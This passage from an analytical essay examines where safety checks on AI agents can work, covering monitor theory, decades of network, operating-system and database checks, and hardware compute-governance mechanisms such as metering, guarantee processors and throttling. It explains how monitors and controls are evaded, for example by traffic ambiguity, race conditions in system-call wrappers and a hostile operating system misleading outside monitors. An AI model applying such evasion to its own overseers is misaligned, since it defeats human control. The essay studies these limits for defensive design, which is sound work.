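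The list becomes valuable if a wrong payment is much worse than a delay to a good one. If a wrong payment costs *w* times as much as a blocked good payment, *w* × P(bad, o) replaces P(bad, o) in the formula. With the list, blocking all payments to new payees is worthwhile once *w* exceeds 982/18, or about 55. Without it, blocking is not worthwhile until *w* reaches 499, and then the company has to block every payment. If *w* is 100, the lowest total cost, measured in blocked good payments, is 2,000 without the list, 1,182 with it and zero with the ledger.

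These calculations assume that the proportions stay fixed. But a fraudster who learns how the check works has a reason to get onto the approved list, where a wrong payment would be hidden among 8,998 good ones. The company could also send payments to new payees to a clerk instead of blocking them. The clerk would examine 1,000 payments instead of 10,000, and could catch 18 of the 20 wrong ones using delivery notes that the check didn't have.

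### Enforcing a stricter rule

If a layer can't enforce the policy people want, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces one policy also enforces any policy that the first implies. But the stricter policy may forbid harmless executions. In the extreme case it forbids everything, which prevents every violation but makes the system useless.

Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file is a substitute of this kind. No halting monitor can enforce exactly the policy that secrets don't leak. But a program that can't send anything after reading a file can't send out the file's contents, provided the definition of "send" is complete. The rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that reads a recipe and then sends a birthday greeting. Systems that track where each piece of data came from can use narrower rules and block less. Blocking of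 harmless actions is also why the agent that Hempel and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks when their monitor ran without its oracle.

A substitute rule guarantees the original only if it is stricter. "Pay only approved payees" is not stricter than "pay only what is owed", because two of the wrong payments in the example go to approved payees. The example also has wrong payments to payees who are not approved, so the only rule based on the list that prevents every wrong payment is to pay no one.

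To do better, the company has to give the runtime something to observe that occurs only with good payments. For example, the accounts department could compare each invoice with the order and the delivery, then issue an authorization that works once, for one payee and one amount. The runtime would refuse any payment without an unused authorization. This is a safety property defined entirely by events at the runtime, and it guarantees that the real-world rule holds as long as the accounts department makes no mistakes and the agent can't forge authorizations. The accounts department still judges what the company owes at the endpoint, as the end-to-end argument suggests.

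The company might instead settle for limiting its daily loss. A runtime can exactly enforce a limit of $5,000 a day, because the limit refers only to amounts and dates. Wrong payments within the limit can still go through. Schneider expected such compromises to be common at low layers. Operating systems can define the minimum access a program needs only in coarse terms, "often forcing security policies to be approximations for what is desired".

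### Whether a specification can capture harm

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that even the best-informed check would face limits, because nobody can fully specify what counts as harm. Young states this as a theorem in information theory. The true status of a case, such as harmful or harmless, is a random variable O, and the AI system's specification of harm is I. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to the theorem, I(O;I) < H(O) whenever H(O) is greater than zero, regardless of the learning algorithm or the amount of data.

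The condition as stated is too weak. By definition, I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains when the specification is known. The inequality is therefore strict exactly when some uncertainty remains. In the payments example, H(O) is about 0.021 bits per payment. The approved list removes about 24% of that uncertainty, so the inequality is strict. But the ledger removes all of it, so the two sides are equal even though H(O) is positive.

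*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) derives the strict inequality I(O;I) < H(O) from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source, and the premise that harm is external to the specification. The data processing inequality only establishes that I(O;I) is no greater than H(O). The strictness comes from the premise, which assumes that the truth about harm contains information missing from the specification. That is plausible for harm in general, since no finite set of rules seems to settle every medical case. But the result then restates the assumption and doesn't provide independent evidence for it.

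An incomplete specification is also not necessarily dangerous. Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment quality. A check that blocks every payment lets no wrong payment through, but it scores zero on this measure because its decisions carry no information about which payments are wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which does not discuss Young's theorem, concludes that "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification", because whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

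The data processing inequality helps decide where to put a check. If a check learns about the world only through the events at its layer, its decisions can't contain more information about the world than those events do. A check with a better model can make better use of the events, but it can't recover a fact that they don't reflect.

Young's remedy is to put physical limits on a machine, for instance on its speed, force or reach, that hold whatever state its software is in. A circuit breaker works this way, since it responds to the current regardless of anyone's intentions. A force limit on a robot arm can prevent some injuries without a definition of harm, but it also prevents some useful work. Such a limit is harder to find for the invoice agent, because a wrong payment can be physically identical to a right one.

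### Whether a system can check its own reading of the rules

Young's other formal result, in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), concerns computing time. Young considers a system that has to interpret ambiguous rules. Each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints exclude some combinations of meanings. The problem is to determine whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

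In Young's example, an AI system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" may mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" may mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" may mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Providing what users request is incompatible with not recording conversations, because a good response needs the history. Actively correcting misconceptions requires "helpful" to mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

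With *n* terms there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint. A fast method that worked for all sets of rules would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

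The proof is sound, but it covers only the task of finding a consistent reading. That may be hard, but checking a given reading takes time proportional to the number of terms and constraints. Developers could settle on a reading in advance, so that a monitor would only have to apply it. A consistent reading also isn't necessarily the intended one. In Young's example, five readings are consistent, and they disagree about what "helpful" means. Young therefore defines a further problem, which is to decide whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. He conjectures that this is even harder, and suggests that the system should stop or ask a person if the readings disagree.

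NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. Some rules are easy to check, such as chains of the form "if these conditions hold, this meaning applies", and Young recommends writing principles in a similar style, with little overlap. He argues against relying on typical cases being easy, because attackers look for the worst ones. This argument has some force if attackers can add their own ambiguous terms and constraints. But in Young's formal problem, the difficulty comes from the rules, which the developer normally writes, and an attacker who only supplies a new situation doesn't make those rules harder to reconcile. Young also suggests that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) may be hard cases in this sense, but offers no experimental evidence.

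Young concludes from the result that a system that answers quickly when its rules are complex can't have verified its interpretation completely, and calls this a "response-time heuristic". The argument assumes that NP-hard problems typically need exponential time in the worst case. NP-completeness alone doesn't establish that, even if no fast method exists, because some running times fall between fast and exponential. The usual support for the claim of exponential time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of Impagliazzo and Paturi, which holds that for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps.

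AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of the algorithm an OpenAI model found as roughly exp(n/√log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which a Claude model discovered, with a formal proof in Lean. Young's translation keeps the number of variables the same, so these algorithms also find consistent readings in less than exponential time.

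The refutation does not make the problem easy, since the new running times still grow faster than any polynomial and Young's NP-completeness proof stands. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, can replace the old one in many proofs of difficulty. The hypothesis rules out algorithms whose running time has an exponent of *n* raised to a fixed power below one. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent, *n*/√log *n*, eventually exceeds every such power.

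The algorithms also have no practical use at present. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, under a simplified model of the running time, that algorithms of Anthropic's type could start to save time on general 3-SAT at about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables.

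The response-time heuristic had a problem even before the refutation, because hypotheses of this kind describe how running time grows as the input becomes very large and give no minimum time for a particular set of rules. Twenty ambiguous terms have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test in less than a second. A quick answer therefore doesn't show that a system with twenty such terms skipped the check.

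## The record in networks, operating systems and applications

Theorems about monitors establish what a check could enforce under ideal conditions. Engineers have put checks in networks, operating systems and applications for more than fifty years, so there is also a record of how well they work in practice. Much of that record supports the end-to-end argument, but some of the most successful protections in computing are in low layers.

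### Damage that passed the lower checks

The faulty gateway at M.I.T. was a single machine, but Stone and Partridge (2000) found similar damage across the Internet. In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, they compared two checks on the same packets. The hardware at each end of a link uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a 32-bit check that should miss only about one damaged packet in 4 billion. TCP has its own 16-bit checksum, which the sending computer calculates and the receiving computer verifies. If packets were damaged only on the links, the CRC would catch nearly all of the damage and the TCP checksum would almost never fail. In traffic from a two-year period, it failed for between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000.

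Stone and Partridge collected nearly 500,000 failing packets and could infer likely causes for about half of the errors, ranging from memory faults to bugs in TCP software. *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (Stone, 2001) quotes Partridge's recollection that some computers damaged about one packet in a hundred. Their faulty network adapters altered the data after the computer had calculated the TCP checksum but before the adapter calculated the CRC, so the CRC matched the damaged data. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) explains that switches leave a similar gap because they recalculate the CRC, so it no longer protects the whole path.

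The TCP checksum also misses some damage. It adds up the data in two-byte units, so it cannot detect when two units swap places. Stone and Partridge estimated that it accepts a damaged packet once in every 16 million to 10 billion packets. That hardly matters for a web page, but a 4-gigabyte file fills about 2.7 million packets. At the higher error rate, about 16% of such files would arrive damaged. Levine's *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating* describes an application that sent files of this size. When its operators began verifying a checksum for each file, they found that about 20% had arrived corrupted.

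Damage can also outlast its cause. Jones's *How Both TCP and Ethernet Checksums Fail* describes a switch at Twitter that corrupted packets. The network discarded most of them, but a few apparently passed both checksums, and at least one put bad data into a cache. Engineers replaced the switch, but also had to clear the cache before the errors stopped.

Storage companies have found comparable gaps. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a 41-month NetApp study of 1.53 million disk drives that found over 400,000 checksum mismatches. The RAID controllers, which spread data across several disks so that it survives a failure, missed 30,000 of them, which only a later scan of the stored data found.

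### Processors that compute wrong answers

Saltzer and colleagues listed a brief processor fault among the dangers to a file transfer. Some processors also have lasting defects that only occasionally produce wrong results. In 2021, *Cores that don't count* reported that a few processor cores at Google had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes miscalculated, often without a crash or an error message. Meta published a similar report the same year. One of its machines occasionally miscalculated a file's size as zero, causing a database to lose files.

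Later studies estimated how many processors silently give wrong results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, ran 633 test programs on more than one million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found that 361 per million did. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated a rate of about 1,000 per million at Google. VentureBeat gives the same rate for Meta. The defective processors that Mitra and colleagues tested produced a median of one wrong output per 1,200 hours (50 days) of checking.

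Alibaba and Google report different success rates for catching these chips before deployment. Wang and colleagues found 90% of Alibaba's faulty processors before the machines entered service. For one Google server platform, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Tests on machines already in the fleet caught another 29%, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events caught 49%, and checks inside important software services caught the last 10%. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Google counted all kinds of defective chips and tested for only a few days before deployment. Alibaba's 90% also leaves out faults that its tests couldn't trigger, and Wang and colleagues know of some.

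Memory chips often contain error-correcting codes, which detect changes in stored bits but not a wrong result that an arithmetic unit produced before storage. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors at ByteDance, where defective graphics processors disrupted the training of language models. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, because some failed only on particular data. The engineers therefore had two groups of processors repeat the same training step on identical inputs. With all sources of randomness removed, the results should match to the last bit, and any difference points to faulty hardware. The engineers have resolved 40 incidents with this method.

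This resembles an end-to-end check because it uses the real workload and compares the results, but it needs a second machine. An application that checks its own work on a defective processor may get the check wrong too. At Alibaba, some processors miscalculated checksums, so an application treated good data as corrupt and kept requesting it. That mistake only wasted time. A processor does more harm if it corrupts a value before the application calculates the first checksum, because the corrupt value will then pass every later comparison.

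### Inspectors in the middle of the network

Some organizations want to inspect traffic on its way to the endpoint, for example to block malware. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, prevents this by hiding the content from every machine between the browser and the website. It also lets the browser verify the website's identity. Inspection products get around HTTPS encryption by splitting the connection. The product poses as the website to the browser, reads the content, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The browser can then check only its connection to the product.

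Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how well these products do the browser's job. Every browser opens a connection with a characteristic list of encryption options. If a connection was identified as coming from Firefox but had a different list, they inferred that a product had intercepted it. They applied this test to nearly 8 billion connections at three large services over one week, then graded the options offered against those of the original browser. The last column in the table multiplies the two before it.

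| Service | Share intercepted | Less secure, among intercepted connections | Less secure, among all connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Online shops | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, U.S. connections | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods that attackers already knew how to break. Durumeric and colleagues also tested products directly. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate devices exposed connections to known attacks, and 18 of 20 products for personal computers reduced security. Some shipped with encryption software years out of date.

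The study measured weaknesses, not break-ins, and it didn't count the malware that the products stopped. Interception also improved security for some old browsers. The products date from 2016, so the percentages may no longer hold. The study does show that when a device in the middle takes over a function the endpoints were already performing well, the user can end up depending on the weaker of two connections while being able to see only one of them.

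A monitor can also watch traffic without altering it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, examined systems that detect attacks by reconstructing the data a computer receives. The rules for Internet traffic leave some unusual cases open, and operating systems handle them differently. A monitor may therefore accept data that the receiving computer discards, or discard data that it accepts, and so analyse a different message from the one the computer received. Ptacek and Newsham tested four leading commercial systems and defeated all of them.

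The packets alone don't determine what the receiver will do with them, so a better detector would not have solved this problem. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed placing a "normalizer" in front of the monitor to rewrite ambiguous traffic so that it can be interpreted in only one way. This works better because the monitor no longer has to predict the receiver's behaviour. The drawback is that the network now alters messages, and some legitimate uses of unusual traffic stop working.

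### The operating system seen from below

Security engineers encountered the semantic gap well before they had AI agents to monitor. Chen and Noble (2001) described it in *When Virtual Is Better Than Real*, which proposed moving security services beneath the operating system. A hypervisor is a program that runs a complete operating system inside a simulated computer, or virtual machine. It can stay in control even if an attacker takes over the operating system inside. The semantic gap arises because the hypervisor handles memory pages and disk blocks, while files, users and running programs are structures the operating system creates from the data in those pages and blocks.

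Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) built a monitor called Livewire that reconstructed the state of an operating system from outside it, using knowledge of how Linux lays out its data. One of its tests compared the programs visible in memory with those the operating system reported. A program missing from the report was probably being hidden. The test does not require judging what a program is for, because a mismatch between the lists is suspicious in itself.

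The reconstruction relies on the data keeping its expected layout. Bahram and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker in control of the operating system could rearrange the data so that outside monitors built a false picture, even though the hypervisor's position protected the monitors' own code. Jain and colleagues (2014) reviewed the field and concluded that engineers had largely solved the problem of decoding an honest operating system, but not a hostile one. Many tools were built on the unstated assumption that the operating system was trustworthy, although distrust of it was the reason for building them.

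Even a check with the right information can fail if the system then acts on something other than what was checked. Programs use system calls to request services such as opening a file. Security tools called system-call wrappers intercept these requests and decide whether to allow them. Watson (2007) studied three wrappers and defeated all of them. The wrapper read the details of a request from the program's memory and approved them, and the operating system then read the same memory again to carry out the request. The program could change the details between the two reads.

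The remedy was to move the check into the operating system. Linux and FreeBSD both gained security frameworks that check a request after the operating system has copied it and identified the actual file. The rule can stay the same, but the check and the action now use a single copy of the request's details.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure in which the operating system applied its rules correctly. The computer company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

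The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to the file, even though the customer did not. The compiler was acting with two sets of permissions, its own for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, and the operating system had no record of which set applied to a given write. The compiler couldn't easily determine this either, since it received only a file name.

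Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Capabilities therefore give the operating system the information it lacked about whose authority the compiler is using when it writes. The single-use payment authorization for an invoice agent works the same way.

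### Database commands and the text inside them

Web applications offer a direct comparison between guarding a component from outside and changing how it receives its input. Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by joining its own text to what a visitor typed, the database may treat part of the visitor's text as a command. Attackers have used this flaw, called SQL injection, to read or alter entire databases.

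A web application firewall sits in front of the site and blocks requests that look like SQL injection attacks. Doing this perfectly would require knowing how the site will combine the text in a request with its own command and how the database will interpret the result. The security company Claroty reported in 2022 that firewalls from five major vendors had failed to detect attacks that used a feature the main databases had supported for years. The vendors updated their products, but a firewall has to keep up with every change in the databases behind it. It also has to let harmless text through, such as a surname with an apostrophe or a forum post about SQL.

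Parameterised queries remove the ambiguity. The application first sends the database a command with gaps in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The application then supplies the visitor's text as values for the gaps. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats the values as data whatever they contain, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

The method protects only the queries that programmers write with it, and the gaps can hold values but not parts of the command, such as table names. It also doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to see the record they asked for. Firewalls are still useful for protecting old applications that nobody can safely rewrite, and other applications while programmers fix a newly discovered flaw. Language models have no equivalent of the fixed command because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a model receives its rules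 and any untrusted text as one input.

### Where lower layers do better than endpoints

Memory protection is one of the oldest and most dependable checks in computing. The operating system assigns each program certain pages of memory, and the processor blocks access to any others. An application could not protect its own memory this way, since the danger comes from other programs on the machine. The check works regardless of what a program is for, but it depends on the memory chips working as designed. Kim and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules and found 110 in which ordinary reads could alter data at locations the program had never accessed.

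The processor's check doesn't cover how a program uses its own memory. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data, and attackers can exploit such errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and the compiled program checks that a position in a list exists before using it.

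Google has been writing much of Android's new code in Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. It estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, compared with 0.2 per million lines of its Rust code.

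The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines. Within the usual statistical margin, the underlying rate could be as high as about 1.1 flaws per million lines, which would still be some 900 times lower than in C and C++. A bigger uncertainty is that researchers have had longer to search the older code. But that can't explain the fall in Android's total, and Vander Stoep also found that Google's developers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

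The one flaw Vander Stoep counted was in code where Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks, and Google found it before release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to running programs, had also surrounded the affected data with memory pages that programs can't access, so the error would have caused a crash instead of letting an attacker take over.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of flaw, and Android still contains a great deal of older code. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a critical flaw that let attackers run code without any action by the user. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports that the next month's release fixed 85 more flaws, including memory corruption in a video decoder and in the software that handles calls.

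Internet source addresses are a case where the lower layer has information that the endpoint lacks. Each packet carries a source address, but the sender can forge it. Attackers use forged addresses to hide, and to make other people's servers send unwanted replies to a victim. The receiving computer can't tell from a packet whether its source address is genuine, but the sender's Internet provider can, because it knows which addresses it assigned to that customer. Ferguson and Senie (2000) therefore recommended that providers discard packets whose source addresses don't belong to the networks they come from.

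The filter is simple and effective, but the provider that pays for it mainly protects other providers' customers. Luckie and colleagues (2019) analysed tests by volunteers around the world and found that at least a quarter of the networks tested still let forged packets out. The volunteers' networks may not be typical. Even so, nearly twenty years after the filter was recommended, the remaining obstacle was largely a lack of incentive.

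A flood of traffic is another danger that an endpoint can't handle alone. Suppose a shop's connection carries 10 gigabits per second, its customers send 1, and an attacker sends 999. The router just before the connection has to discard 99% of the traffic. If it discards packets at random, only one customer packet in a hundred reaches the shop, however good the shop's own filters are. A provider with more capacity has to remove the flood earlier. The provider can't be certain which packets are unwanted, because a popular sale also produces a surge. But it can drop some good packets without lasting harm, since customers' computers will send them again.

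### What the successes have in common

One explanation for this record is that a check at a lower layer works when its rule is stated in terms that layer defines, such as pages for memory protection and addresses for source filtering. Web firewalls and network monitors, which depend on predicting how another program will interpret data, do worse.

The explanation is incomplete, because some checks failed at rules of this kind. Correct multiplication is as basic a rule as a chip has, yet defective processors break it without any sign of error. System-call wrappers also failed, although they applied rules about files, which operating systems define. These checks either shared the defect they were supposed to detect or examined something other than what took effect. Parameterised queries and the checks inside Linux avoid the second problem because the component that acts on the input also determines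 what it means.

A rule can also be enforced perfectly and still protect no one. Tymshare's operating system enforced its permissions, and the compiler still destroyed the billing records. Memory safety is more valuable because many takeovers depend on a memory error and legitimate programs never need one, so forbidding these errors stops a large class of attacks and almost no useful work. Blocking forged source addresses works similarly, since few legitimate senders have a reason to use them. For the invoice agent, no comparable rule about memory pages or network packets would stop harmful actions while allowing useful ones.

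## Checks in the chip and its firmware

Memory protection is dependable because its rule concerns only programs and pages of memory, which the processor handles directly. Several proposals for governing AI would give chips similar rules, such as a limit on the number of operations they may perform. A chip can apply such rules exactly, and a model has few ways to interfere with circuits beneath its software. It is much less clear how closely these rules relate to harm.

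### Rules a chip can apply exactly

A chip can count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already has counters for arithmetic, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. A chip can also limit its speed by slowing its clock or rationing its memory. It can isolate one program's data from another program, and some chips offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read. At startup, the chip can reject firmware that lacks an approved digital signature. Some researchers propose hardware that would also require a mathematical proof that a program is safe.

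Chips can also store secret keys and use them only under set conditions. If a developer encrypts a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, someone who steals the file cannot run the model without the key.

All these rules are exact only for quantities the chip itself can measure. A counter records the operations of one chip, but legal thresholds apply to the training of a model, which may use thousands of chips for months. A single chip's counter doesn't show which operations belonged to the same training run or which work was duplicated, so someone has to establish this separately to get a correct total.

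### Metering and licences

A meter becomes a control if the chip stops at a limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose tamper-proof caps on operations as part of a "pause button" for large training runs. Ansari describes a more detailed design, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Renewing the allowance takes four steps:

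1. The block generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a licence that contains the number and carries the authority's digital signature.
3. The block verifies the signature and the number, then renews its allowance. An old licence doesn't work again, because it contains the wrong number.
4. If no valid licence arrives before the allowance reaches zero, the block disables a piece of essential circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

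Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers this budget tight, because the blocks also need defences against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. A gentler scheme from the research organization RAND would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take 100 days.

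No working prototype of this kind of on-chip metering exists. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread enough.

"No operation without an allowance" is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and a chip without flaws could enforce it completely. The operating licence resembles the single-use authorization for an invoice payment, since both pass a decision down the stack from someone with more information. But the payment authorization covers only one payee and one amount, while the licence permits any calculation until the allowance runs out, including running an agent that pays a fraudster.

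### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism whose rules could change after the chip leaves the factory. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this second processor. The design aims to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor: the enclosure protects the guarantee processor from tampering, traffic cannot bypass it, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that outsiders can examine it.

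The guarantee processor could sign claims about the chip's work. For example, it could confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Processors in different enclosures could authenticate one another and combine their records to total the operations in a training run spread across them. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

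The device could enforce rules as well as verify claims. It might block large training jobs that lack a current licence, or encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them. A developer could then let customers abroad run its model privately while ensuring they kept its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip should stop working if its owner goes, say, three months without installing a firmware update. The owner alone or a group of states could control changes to the rules. An owner who can change the rules can also remove them, so changes to a rule meant to bind the owner must require someone else's approval.

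Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device cannot recognise all misuse, because misuse depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip. In their example, a model looks for vulnerabilities in a computer system, and the calculation may be the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. The device can distinguish the two cases only if the calculations differ. Lin and Wonham's observability condition leads to the same conclusion for any monitor. Petrie and colleagues also expect early versions to compromise on security, and think a very high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

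### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the 2022–2026 literature on hardware governance, sorted its proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated their feasibility. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" seem possible but lack a working prototype. There is no clear way to build "speculative" mechanisms. Some mechanisms appear more than once in the table because they have an easy version and a hard version with different ratings. Ansari groups the mechanisms by function, but the table's columns here separate those that rely on the chip or its firmware from those that don't.

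| Rating | In the chip or its firmware | Outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None | Cloud billing records; workload recognition with cooperative users; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Location tracking by software; attestation with existing commercial features | Workload recognition despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; external limits on networking; controls on chipmaking supplies |
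| Requires R&D | Operation metering; attestation of workloads; proof of how a model was trained; guarantee processors; attestation that resists governments; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware | None |
| Speculative | Joint control of training by several parties; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, on political grounds | None |

Every mechanism that authorities could deploy today works without a new chip function. Many of these mechanisms also use records that a chip doesn't have, such as the name on a cloud customer's account. The ratings summarize published evidence and are not the result of tests, though Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

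Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgement about readiness in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think security features in chips could eventually verify claims with the smallest margin of error, but that states could evade them until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programs are much closer to being ready, though their effectiveness is unclear.

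Ansari argues that governance hardware can be useful even if it can be broken. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for flaws in firmware and software, which existing security techniques can address. A state could alter a chip in a specialized laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The greater danger from states is a weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends making evasion cost private actors more than compliance, and ensuring that an attack by a state leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

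### Slowing a model down

An off-switch stops every program on a chip, which is a drastic response to weak evidence of misbehaviour. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, examined ways to slow language models to varying degrees, using controls that software cannot access. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and ran calculations from modern language models on the simulated chip while restricting one resource at a time.

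A language model works in two phases that use memory differently. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and repeatedly reuses data from the L2 cache, a fast memory that the chip's cores share. During decode, it produces the reply token by token and does little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. Reducing the cache to one eighth of its size cut prefill performance by up to 80% but barely affected decode. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had little effect on prefill but cut decode performance by 80%, which means decode took five times as long.

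Ma and Forzani selected four controls: the size, delay and bandwidth of the L2 cache, and the rate at which each core can access a smaller memory of its own. The controls reuse familiar circuit designs and need fewer than about 10,000 additional flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. After a change, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. These results come from a simulator, not a manufactured chip. The controls respond to patterns of memory use, so they would slow any other program that used memory in the same way.

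The controls do not detect misbehaviour. Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate research problem and focus on what happens after something else triggers the slowdown. The trigger might be a classifier on the chip, which would require a better understanding of how models work internally. It might also be a signed command from an outside authority, which would need its own evidence, perhaps from a detector in a higher layer.

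A slowdown could give people time to investigate, or push the user towards a weaker but faster model. Both would help against harms that require a lot of output, such as a long search for software vulnerabilities. But the invoice agent can make a wrong payment with a short message. If that message normally took ten seconds to write, a fivefold slowdown would delay the loss by only 40 seconds.

### Operation counts as a stand-in for danger

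Caps on training rest on the assumption that models trained with more operations are more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Gomes explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that such a threshold is a proxy for risk, but they prefer it to tests of dangerous capabilities, which can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A cap on operations can also take effect before the model exists.

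Figures from Anthropic show how loosely a model's capability can be tied to the amount of computation used to train it. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, according to a disclosure by Kaplan reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure accompanied Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a figure that reflects how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training.

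*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure also covers the later stages of training. Its author fears that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may soon miss dangerous models. A reply points out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

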